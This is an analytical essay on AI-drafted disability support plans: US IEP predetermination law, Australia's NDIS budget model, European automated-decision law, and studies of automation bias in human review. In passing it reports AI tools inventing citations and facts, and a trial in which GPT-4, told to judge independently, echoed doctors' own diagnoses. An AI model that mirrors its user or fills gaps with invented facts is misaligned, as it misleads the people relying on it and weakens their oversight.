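The IDEA guarantees each eligible child a free appropriate public education (FAPE). Judges ask whether the school followed the required procedures and whether the plan's content is good enough. A procedural fault doesn't automatically entitle the family to a remedy. The statute, as quoted in Special Education Action's *What is Predetermination?*, allows a hearing officer to find a denial of FAPE if the fault "significantly impeded the parents' opportunity to participate" in the decision. A fault that deprives the child of an educational opportunity can also be enough.

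Courts usually don't excuse predetermination, because it shuts parents out of the decision, but they often excuse gaps in the document. David Nack's sixth-grade plan gave no baseline for measuring his progress, but the Sixth Circuit excused this because his objectives were measurable and his test results showed that he had benefited. A language model could easily prompt a teacher for a missing baseline. AI may therefore prevent many of the faults that courts forgive, without making predetermination less likely.

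In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a plan's content must be reasonably calculated to let the child make "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". Some appeals courts had previously accepted much less. One required only a benefit that was "more than minimal or trivial", according to the State of Indiana's *EDR Working Group Memo* (2019). A plan still only has to be reasonable, not ideal, and judges mostly defer to the school's choice of methods.

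Under *Endrew F.*, that deference depends on school staff having applied their expertise and exercised judgment, and judges can expect "a cogent and responsive explanation" of the school's decisions. The Eleventh Circuit accepted such an explanation in *C.B. v. Henry County School District* (2026). A Georgia school had moved a boy with Down syndrome to a different special education class for language arts and math, against his parents' wishes. The school explained that he could not keep up in the old class, even with accommodations, and that the new one had more visual supports and a curriculum adapted to his abilities. Part of the evidence was a transcript of the IEP meeting, where his teacher had described his progress. She did not testify at the later hearing, so the school had to rely on what she had said at the meeting to support its reasoning.

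A family can win on either the quality of the plan or the procedure. The Eleventh Circuit (2014) held in a Florida case that when a plan is too poor to give the student access to an education, the parents' eligibility for reimbursement doesn't depend on whether the school followed the procedures. The Spielbergs won on procedure alone, and the appeals court never decided whether the local school would have suited Jonathan. To that extent, the law protects deliberation even where the plan might have been good.

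### Three versions of Jackson's meeting

In one invented version, Jackson's teacher has a chatbot draft his plan and sends it to the Millers a week before the meeting, marked as a proposal. There, the Millers explain how much he dislikes standing out, and the team replaces the sessions down the hall with help in his ordinary classroom. This follows the Department's advice closely, and a claim of predetermination would almost certainly fail. The claim would be stronger if staff had been willing to reword his goals but not to discuss where he would be taught.

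The team would also have to write the change into the plan. In the Tenth Circuit case *Sytsema Ex Rel. Sytsema v. Academy School District No. 20* (2008), the district offered a boy with autism 10.75 hours of services a week in a draft IEP. Staff later raised the offer to 20 hours in a conversation with his parents but never amended the draft. The court ruled that judges should assess only the written plan. If Jackson's team agrees on classroom help and nobody corrects the chatbot's paragraphs about separate sessions, the school may have to defend a plan it no longer meant to follow.

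Suppose the Millers first see the draft at the meeting. The teacher reads it aloud and asks for questions. Nobody has any, and everyone signs after ten minutes. If the document was already final, the school has done what the Department's commentary forbids. An opinion in *Hjortness Ex Rel. Hjortness v. Neenah Joint School District* quotes an earlier ruling that meetings would violate the IDEA if they were "nothing but an elaborate effort to ratify" a decision the district had already made.

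But the teacher could truthfully testify that she would have changed anything the Millers questioned. They asked for nothing, so nobody refused them anything, and a short meeting does not prove her mind was closed. Their best argument would be that they had no time to study the draft and didn't know they could change it. Two hearing officers might well decide such a case differently.

In the last version, Mrs. Miller asks why Jackson should read three-syllable words with 80% accuracy. The teacher who had the chatbot draft the goal doesn't know. She may be willing to drop it, so this is not predetermination. But if the goal stays and the family challenges the plan, a school that cannot explain its decision has not met the expectation in *Endrew F.*, and a judge has less reason to defer to the school's expertise because nobody applied it.

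The school might still win, because judges look at the whole plan and one unexplained goal may not make it unreasonable. A reading specialist could also defend the goal at the hearing with good reasons that nobody had thought of when the team adopted it, and the teacher could ask the chatbot for a reason. An explanation first given after the parents complain is therefore weaker evidence of deliberation.

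### Open minds that a draft has already influenced

Predetermination cases involve people who had already made up their minds, but automation bias and anchoring also affect people who sincerely believe they haven't. Most of the German lawyers who rolled dice, and most of the people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, could have testified that they had kept an open mind, and the court would have had no memo or remark to show otherwise.

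Parents can also prove more easily that a school had a closed mind when they asked for something and the school refused. If a draft leaves something out, there may be no request and no refusal. If Jackson's draft does not mention software that reads texts aloud, and the Millers have never heard of it, they won't ask for it.

The team has a separate duty to consider assistive technology, but a school may need very little evidence to show that it has done so. In the Williamson County case, the mother argued that staff had never considered whether her son needed any. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected her argument because the plan listed the use of technology for notes and assignments among his accommodations. People had written that line, but a chatbot might add it to every plan, and it would look like equally good evidence that the team had considered the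 question.

The judges' emphasis on services is another difficulty. In the Deal case, the parents' contributions to the present levels and goals did not help the district, because the services stayed fixed. With an AI draft, the description of the child may steer the choice of services, even when the team is entirely open about them. If the draft describes Jackson mainly as a boy who cannot decode long words, sessions with a specialist will seem the obvious choice.

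It is also unclear whose mind a court should examine when no person chose the placement in the draft. Parents might argue that the tool works like an unofficial policy. If it proposed a separate classroom for every child with dyslexia and staff nearly always agreed, the pattern would resemble the district's refusals in the Deal case, where the Sixth Circuit wrote that the IDEA does not allow a "one size fits all" approach. But the parents would need many other children's plans to show the pattern, and the district could answer that staff had considered each child and agreed with the tool.

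Courts have good reasons not to go further, since a rule against being influenced by a draft would be almost impossible to apply and would forbid useful preparation along with the harmful kind. Lawyers' advice to schools goes a little beyond the legal minimum. LRP Publications' *Know the difference between preparation, predetermination* (2015) recommends that teams print "DRAFT" on the document, avoid statements about placement before the meeting, and consider alternatives to the recommended placement as well as the parents' objections to it. The label may help the Millers to speak up, but it does not reduce the first proposal's influence on the team. Discussing an alternative at least gives the team something to compare with the first proposal.

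### Invented citations and state guidance

*Wilkes v. Canyons School District* (D. Utah 2026), a case involving citations invented by AI, has little bearing on what counts as deliberation over a draft. The parents of an autistic boy sued over several years of his schooling, and their complaint cited nonexistent cases to argue that they could include events from outside the usual two-year limit. In March the judge put off ruling on that claim and ordered a hearing on the citations. Zirkel (2026) reports in *Special Education Legal Alert* that in May the court penalized the parents' lawyer and sided with the district on the older events.

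The parents alleged something close to predetermination, though nobody in the case alleged that AI had drafted an IEP. They called the May 2023 decision to end their son's IEP "premeditated" and said that staff put together a Section 504 plan within minutes of their objection. The court could still rule on that meeting because it fell within the two-year time limit.

Other school cases from early 2026 concern lawyers' mistakes. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, the district's lawyers found two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation in the family's papers. Dorsey (2026) reports in *Mich. School Gets Disability, Bias Claims Out Of Student's Suit* that a Michigan judge penalized a student's lawyer over a false citation that AI may have produced. The lawyers who filed these papers had a professional duty to check them,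 and their clients could suffer for the mistakes. The cases are therefore examples of commission errors by reviewers, but they don't help a school decide how to use a draft.

Schools have to look to state guidance on using AI for IEPs, and it varies. Georgia advises against it, while Ohio allows staff to draft with it. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce also asks districts to define how staff may use AI for evaluation reports, progress reports and written notices to parents. It advises that families "should be informed" when AI helps develop an IEP, which is weaker than a legal duty to tell them.

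Federal law does not require an IEP to include who or what drafted it, and the U.S. Department of Education (2006) wrote that it cannot require information beyond what the statute explicitly requires. Parents have a right to examine all records relating to their child, so they could ask for the teacher's prompts and the chatbot's first version, although a school might dispute that these are such records. Even if the school wrongly withheld them, the parents would probably have to show that this had harmed the child or kept the parents from taking part.

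The written notices can serve as evidence of deliberation. When a school proposes or refuses a change, its notice must describe the other options the team considered and why the team rejected them. In the Williamson County case, the notice's comparison of the two schools' class sizes, staffing and counseling helped persuade the judge that the district had not ruled out the private school in advance. A chatbot can write such a comparison for options the team never discussed. If the teacher sends it uncorrected, a judge may later read it as a record of a discussion that did not happen.

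## How other laws treat human approval of a machine's proposal

American special education law presumes that a team can change a draft, and the legal question is whether it was willing to. In Australia, the officials who approve disability support plans may soon have no power to change the budgets in them. Lawmakers and judges elsewhere have also had to decide when approving a machine's proposal counts as making a decision.

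### Draft packages that Australian planners could change

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 750,000 Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. An official called a delegate must approve each person's plan, which includes a budget. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, has long started from a "typical support package". According to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, a program bases this package on a person's age, disability and level of function, and on the average needs of people in the same categories. Staff can change the package if it doesn't suit the person. Guardian Australia reported in 2025 that the agency used machine learning to help draft budgets, and that staff still made the decision.

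These drafts raise the same questions as an AI-drafted IEP, because a planner who is free to change a figure may still be anchored by it. Researchers at the University of New South Wales complained that families saw only the results, which could look like arbitrary cuts. In response to a freedom of information request for documents about the algorithms, the agency said it did not use algorithms to assess plan funding. iTnews suggests the agency may have meant that algorithms guided the assessment but did not make it.

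An earlier government had planned to rely on a tool more heavily. Contracted health professionals would have matched each person to one of 400 "personas", which would have determined the person's budget. The government dropped the plan in July 2021 after disability groups objected that 400 types could not capture people's needs.

### A budget the delegate cannot alter

The current government's new model also calculates a budget from an assessment. Lyons (2025) reported on a staff briefing about it in the Guardian Australia article *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut under sweeping overhaul*. An agency assessor uses a questionnaire called I-CAN to talk with the person about their daily life, the help they need, their living arrangements and any help from family. The assessor may add more detailed assessments, such as whether the person needs a wheelchair.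 A computer program then generates a budget from the answers.

At the briefing, a staff member asked who would decide the funding. A director explained that the result, unlike the typical support package, was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for another one, but could not change the budget. Another manager described the delegate as a "quality assurer" who signs off on the plan.

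The agency told Lyons that this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would do the assessments. It said the model would reduce human error, make plans more consistent and save people the cost of collecting medical evidence. Two people with the same needs should not get different budgets just because they had different planners, and a delegate with no power to adjust the figure cannot favor one of them.

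Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) reject the agency's description in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They argue that a human makes a system less automated only if that person has "real power over the outcome". They compare the model to an aged-care tool, introduced in 2024, whose results human assessors must accept. By March 2026 people had requested 834 reviews of that tool's results, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool. The number of requests is hard to interpret without the number of assessments, but the investigation suggests that the complaints were serious.

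The new NDIS model leaves room for human judgment in the assessment. Assessors decide how to record what people tell them, much as Polish job center clerks could influence a profile through the answers they entered. The person being assessed can also correct the record before the program calculates anything. But if the questions miss something important about that person, neither the assessor nor the delegate can add money for it.

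The government also intends to put more of most people's budgets into a flexible fund that they can spend on the support they choose. The person with the disability, rather than the planner, would then do some of the deliberating about what help to buy. Many people may welcome this, provided the total budget is enough.

### What the August 2026 law provides

On August 19, 2026, Parliament passed a law changing the scheme, and it received assent the next day (NDIS, 2026). Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that a budget must come from applying a fixed method to the assessment. The method may cap funding for a type of support, and may set an amount below what the support costs. The memorandum describes the bill before the Senate's final amendments on August 18, so the Act may differ in some details.

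The rules for the method are still being prepared. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, describes what they would contain. A delegate would check that the assessment report is complete and follows the rules, discuss any concerns with the person, and consider whether to order a replacement assessment. The delegate would then review the budget as part of approving the plan. The paper does not explain what a delegate could do about a budget that looks too low, other than question the assessment. This fits the director's account from 2025, although the paper doesn't expressly forbid delegates to change a budget.

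The law has separate rules for decisions that a computer program makes without a delegate. The agency's chief executive can give a program certain tasks, including processing claims for payment and sorting supports into groups in older plans. Calculating the new budgets is not one of these tasks, but the minister can add it through an instrument that Parliament may reject. If a task involves judgment, the chief executive must first publish a procedure that lists objective circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. For example, a program might approve an inexpensive piece of equipment from a standard list. Any case that doesn't fit the circumstances in the procedure must go to a person.

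When the law requires the agency to notify a person affected by a program's decision under these provisions, the notice must disclose that a computer made the decision. The chief executive can replace a wrong decision, and the agency must report on such errors every year. But according to a note in the law, a program needs no special authority if it only helps a human decision-maker, for instance by doing calculations or recommending an outcome. Because a delegate approves the new budgets, they may escape these safeguards even if the delegate cannot change the figure. Brennan and colleagues want the safeguards to cover any decision that automation materially influences and that could affect someone's rights.

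The law also narrows what assessors may consider. They could previously use anything in the agency's records about the person, but the new rules will list what they must consider and what they must ignore. The government made this change after complaints that assessors might rely on irrelevant or incorrect records. In December 2025, twelve disability organizations objected in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* that nothing guaranteed that assessors would consider the written evidence people supplied. They also argued that people cannot challenge a budget without seeing how the program reached it. The law requires assessors to consider reports the agency has asked for, but the rules will determine whether they must read reports that people send in unasked.

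### What people can appeal, and when

People will still be able to appeal against the approval of their plan, first within the agency and then to the Administrative Review Tribunal, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026). They cannot appeal against the assessment separately. Brennan and colleagues quote the department describing the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan".

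At present the tribunal can change a plan itself. Managers at the 2025 briefing had received legal advice that under the new model it could only order another assessment. According to the memorandum, too, the tribunal would arrange a replacement assessment, to be carried out by agency staff, a consultant engaged by the agency or someone named in the rules. Since the tribunal uses the chief executive's powers, it would presumably have to apply the same budget method to the new answers. If the assessor had recorded her answers correctly, a person could then lose even after proving that the budget doesn't meet her needs.

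In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases to the tribunal against the agency's decisions, and the decision changed in 73% of cases. As with English appeals, this is weak evidence about the typical plan, but it suggests that somebody's power to change a plan mattered to several thousand people a year.

The new model was due to start in mid-2026. After consulting people with disabilities, their families and advocates, the government postponed it to April 1, 2027. Adults will move to it gradually, and everyone in the scheme should have moved by December 2030. The department took comments on the last four of the eight rules until October 14, 2026, and planned to publish drafts of all eight later that year.

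### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

American courts have ruled on care budgets set by a formula. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for home care as well as medical treatment. Because people who qualify have a legal right to this help, the Constitution's guarantee of due process applies when a state cuts it. The state must tell them why and give them a fair chance to object.

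In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the tool Idaho used to set their care budgets. An assessor interviewed each person, and a formula turned the answers into a dollar amount. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2015 that the state's notices had to explain why it was reducing someone's budget. In 2016 a federal district judge ruled that the formula itself was so unreliable that it deprived people of care arbitrarily, and ordered the state to fix it and test it regularly. According to Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors before building the formula from the rest.

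Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a person needed. That year the state replaced their judgment with a formula. A nurse still visited and asked the questions, but a program sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found that the state's notices did not properly explain such cuts. In a separate case in 2018, a state judge struck down the rule that adopted the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice of it. Testimony also showed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy. The nurses could not see this error in the result and had no power to correct it.

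Under these rulings, a state may use a formula to set the number of hours if it adopts the formula lawfully, the results are reliable, and people can find out the reasons for a result and contest it. None of the rulings required a human to choose the number, so they protect people from a bad calculation more than from a lack of deliberation. The IDEA requires more, because it assigns the decision to a team that includes the parents.

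### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law comes closer to testing who made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under regulators' guidance, Article 22 still applies if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A delegate who could not alter a budget would lack the required authority, and a caseworker who signed a draft without opening the reports would not have considered all the relevant data.

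In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a loan to a person whom SCHUFA had scored. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

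The ruling depends on what happens in practice, so a lender's formal freedom to ignore the score was not enough. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. By analogy, if caseworkers approved nearly every draft from an AI tool unchanged, a family could argue that the tool had made the decision.

A high approval rate alone would be weak evidence, however, because caseworkers might have made the same choices without a draft, as the Wisconsin bail commissioners often did without a recommendation. The analogy with SCHUFA is also imperfect, because a council that runs the tool and signs the plan cannot claim another organization made the decision.

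In 2025 the Court of Justice clarified what such a company must explain, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system actually used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. An IEP or EHC plan already contains reasons in plain language, but if a language model wrote them, they may not describe how anyone chose the support.

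### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this bias, especially when the system recommends decisions, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

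Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Under the amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, the article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as education and public benefits. A school or council in the EU that buys a drafting tool before then won't yet have its protection.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover every drafting tool. The high-risk list includes systems that assess what level of education someone should receive, and systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. But the Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A program that copies recommendations from a psychologist's report into a council's template might be exempt. One that uses test scores to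 propose goals and services for a boy like Jackson would be less likely to be exempt, because automatically evaluating someone from personal data is profiling.

Experiments on reviewers give little reason to think that awareness is enough. Training did not protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from wrong advice, and warning people about AI's distortions did not reliably make them edit more. The power to override the output matters more, but Article 14 does not require anyone to show how often reviewers use it. A supplier could comply by including a clear warning and an edit button, even if reviewers accepted almost everything.

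### Draft plans and surrendered discretion in England

In England, the Children and Families Act 2014 and its regulations require a council to send parents the draft EHC plan and give them at least 15 days to comment. The draft must not name a school, and parents can request a particular one. They can also ask to meet a council officer. The council must send the professional advice behind the plan too, so a parent can check, for example, whether the three sessions a week in the speech therapist's report have become two in the draft.

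This is better suited than the American rules to the AI drafting tools that councils now use, because parents get time with the draft before the plan is final. But the draft already frames their child's needs when they comment on it, and the council can reject their comments or, as in Hertfordshire, leave in errors they pointed out. Parents who disagree with the final plan can appeal to a tribunal, which can order the council to change the description of needs, the support or the school. The Australian tribunal may not be able to do as much under the new model.

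English judges also apply an older rule that when Parliament gives an official a choice, the official must really make it. In *Lavender v. Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal, since the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A caseworker who approved whatever the program wrote would be in much the same position as the housing minister.

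Officials may still follow a policy if they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *British Oxygen v. Board of Trade* (1970), where the government's policy was to refuse grants for items costing less than £25. The court upheld the refusal of grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. A council could likewise begin every plan with an AI draft if its caseworkers remained open to changing it. The British rule is close to the American rule on predetermination, and it is just as hard to enforce against someone who defers to a draft without realizing it.

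Britain's data protection law now has its own version of the Article 22 test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. A caseworker who reads the reports and corrects the draft is clearly meaningfully involved. Courts have not yet settled how much less involvement would be enough.

### One signature under different tests

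These laws would treat two kinds of approval quite differently. In one, a caseworker signs an AI-drafted plan without reading the reports, although she could change anything in the plan. In the other, a delegate studies a different person's case carefully and concludes that the budget is too low, but has no power to raise it.

| What the law tests | Caseworker who could change the plan but doesn't look | Delegate who looks but can't change the budget |
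|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result (Article 22 guidance, in part) | Passes | Fails |
| Actual influence of the machine (SCHUFA) | Probably fails | Fails |
| Awareness of bias and power to override (Article 14) | Could pass, with a suitable tool and training | Fails |
| Reasons and a fair chance to object (*K.W.* and Arkansas) | Could pass | Could pass |
| Surrender of discretion (English public law) | Fails, if anyone can prove it | Passes, if Parliament itself fixed the method |

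The power to change the result is the easiest to establish, because an official can point to a rule or an edit button. Deliberation is futile without that power, but an approver can have the power and still not deliberate.

A requirement to give reasons worked well against the formulas in Idaho and Arkansas, which produced numbers that the states had to justify. The same requirement is a weaker check on a language model, which writes a justification along with the proposal.

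The SCHUFA test comes closest to addressing who decided. It would cover the caseworker even though she was free to change the draft and the plan contained good reasons. It might also cover a careful colleague who approved most drafts because they were right, unless the council could show what the colleague would have written on her own.

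## Can a different workflow restore deliberation?

A caseworker with the power to change a plan may still sign it without reading the reports. A law can do little about that, but her council can do more because it decides the order in which she works, what the draft looks like and what she has to record. At present, the draft usually comes early, and the caseworker then reviews and refines it, as Agilisys describes for its English tool. In this draft-first workflow, people see the machine's proposal before recording their own view. In a judgment-first workflow, they record their view before seeing the proposal.

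The process can fail because reviewers miss errors, because a sound draft anchors their judgment, or because the school has settled the outcome before the parents speak. A change of workflow can help with one of these failures and do nothing for another.

### Recording a view before seeing the draft

Asking people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's is mainly a remedy for anchoring. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group could read an analysis by a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then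 pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them. The system was meant to compare the doctor's reasoning with its own, mark points of agreement and criticize each diagnosis.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The three-point gap could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten points. But the doctors who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference.

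Doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

These results don't support the idea that judgment-first makes decisions more accurate. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so doctors who relied on it did well, and the researchers did not insert errors to test which order protected doctors better against bad advice. The trial also scored only the doctors' answers, so those who saw the AI's view first could score well by copying it. Every doctor who followed the judgment-first instructions had considered the case before seeing the AI's view. For a plan that the law requires people to work out themselves, considering the case first may matter more than a three-point difference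 in score.

Recording a view did not stop the doctors from changing it. In the judgment-first group, all 14 doctors who asked the AI no further questions still revised something.

The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had those answers, compared with 3% when it didn't. Similarly, a teacher who types her priorities into a chatbot and asks for a plan may get her own view back in better prose and mistake it for a second opinion.

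A caseworker can get part of the benefit by reading the reports before the draft. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw user reviews and an AI summary, then reported their attitude and their intention to buy. The summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. Shopping is very different from planning a child's support, but reading the reports first takes no extra time if the caseworker was going to read them anyway.

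Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice gives only limited protection against automation bias. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had already made their own estimates, yet on average they moved about halfway toward the advice (a weight of advice of 0.51). They may have forgotten their estimates by the time they saw the advice, and a teacher with her own notes in front of her might move less.

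### Pauses and compulsory questions

Some tools interrupt the reviewer instead of asking for a full written view. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions and hope they make people think before accepting a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice before seeing them.

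| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion after a click, a wait or a first choice | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The interruptions helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three kinds of interruption did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that choosing first works better than waiting half a minute. People who trusted the AI and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. A district that chooses the drafting tool its staff most enjoy using could therefore end up with the one they check least.

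*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such interruptions failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

An experiment with longer texts comes closer to reviewing an IEP. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a draft by GPT-4o and the plan it had followed. Three of the plans contained an error. Before giving their final feedback, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

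People who looked for assumptions accepted the faulty work least often. Those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often, even though participants found these questions more helpful than the ones about assumptions. But neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, although people who answered them gave less accurate feedback than the control group in a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants and tasks.

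A tool could ask Jackson's teacher what the draft assumes about why he doesn't finish long reading assignments. That is a good question, and it might lead her to talk to the Millers. But if the tool asks it for all 35 of her students, she may soon start giving a standard answer.

### Warnings, explanations and accountability

Warnings appeal to suppliers because they take almost no time to read. Psychologists tested them decades ago in research on flying. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes experiments in which students flew simulated flights with a computer that told them when to act. The computer sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction, but the students knew that their other instruments were always right. They missed an average of 2.4 of the six events the computer failed to announce, while students who flew without it missed 0.2 of the same six. The comparison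 with a group that had no computer makes this unusually clean evidence that the aid caused omission errors.

In a second experiment, Skitka's team tried to prevent the errors. Showing the word "Verify" with each instruction, teaching students that they must check, and having them work in pairs all made no difference. (The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, so the experiment did not test a reviewer who could pay full attention.) Training about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of six to 2.6 but had no effect on omission errors. A teacher with such training might delete more false statements from Jackson's draft and still not notice that it leaves out assistive technology.

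Tools can also show a confidence level with their suggestions. In the experiment with meals, some people saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low, and they did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A more basic difficulty with individual plans is that it is hard to know what 80% confidence in a reading goal would mean, while 80% confidence that a picture contains rice is easy to understand.

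Explanations seem a better match for a plan, since a teacher needs reasons for a goal, but the evidence on them is poor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations that highlighted the parts of an image the AI had used. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with these explanations and 231 saw them without. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they had a sound AI and its explanations. Their accuracy fell when the AI was biased, and explanations did not prevent this, even though they plainly showed the AI relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

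Written explanations can do harm by making people rely more on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong.

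*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Parts of a plan meet that condition, since comparing "two sessions a week" with the therapist's report is quicker than writing the whole section. But Jackson's teacher can't check whether decoding should be his main goal without weighing the alternatives, which is about as much work as choosing the goal herself.

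Accountability might give her a reason to do that work. In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on how they performed. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A signature line on an IEP resembles the accountability the researchers imposed. A teacher who expects Mrs. Miller to ask why Jackson needs a particular goal may feel more accountable, though only if parents do ask such questions.

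### Outlines, blanks, rival drafts and citations

A developer can change the draft itself rather than how people review it. The Foo Law Lab suggests that IEP tools might produce bulleted outlines instead of prose, so that an expert has to consider and develop each suggestion. A teacher could not paste "decoding, longer words" into a plan without deciding what it meant for Jackson. She would also lose much of the time the tool had saved her. The topics would still come from the tool, so an outline would reduce thoughtless copying more than anchoring.

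No published trial appears to have tested outlines for individual plans. The closest evidence, from research that *AI Watchdog* cites, is discouraging. Showing people part of an AI's solution made them less likely to rely on wrong answers than giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced that reliance further. A partial solution may also give people less to check. However, those tasks had right answers, whereas an outline is meant to make a teacher supply her own content.

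A more modest change would be for the tool to leave blanks where it lacks information. The Georgetown group found that a tool would make up a missing grade level. A related tool for behavior plans gave an unnamed 16-year-old the name Jordan. A better tool could leave the space empty and note "no information on how he reads at home." The teacher would then have to call the Millers, which takes longer than accepting an invented answer but might uncover the recordings he listens to. Blanks would protect against invented facts and some omissions, but only on subjects the template covers. They also appear to be untested in IEPs.

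A tool could also show the team rival drafts. Language models already produce different plans from the same notes, so a second draft takes almost no effort to make, although somebody has to read it. If one draft builds Jackson's year around decoding and another around longer texts, the team can't treat either as the obvious starting point. The tool would need to make the drafts differ deliberately, because random variations may all set the success mark at 80% and leave out assistive technology, and the team might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

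The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers indirect support for showing people two drafts. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, however, so this evidence is limited. The finding also concerns spotting errors, whereas people given two sound drafts would have to choose between them.

Researchers have more directly tested the effect of citations, a feature Agilisys advertises for its EHC plan drafts. In Kim's experiment, links to sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

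A study of doctors found that this can lead to false reliance on AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The sources helped indicate whether the AI was right. It was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, and 66% of the time when they did not.

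But some citations seemed to support wrong answers. When physicians had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only eight of 23 if they thought a source supported it. The study shows that answering first gave physicians only weak protection against a wrong AI answer that looked well sourced. The numbers are small, though, and every physician saw citations, so the study can't show what would have happened without them.

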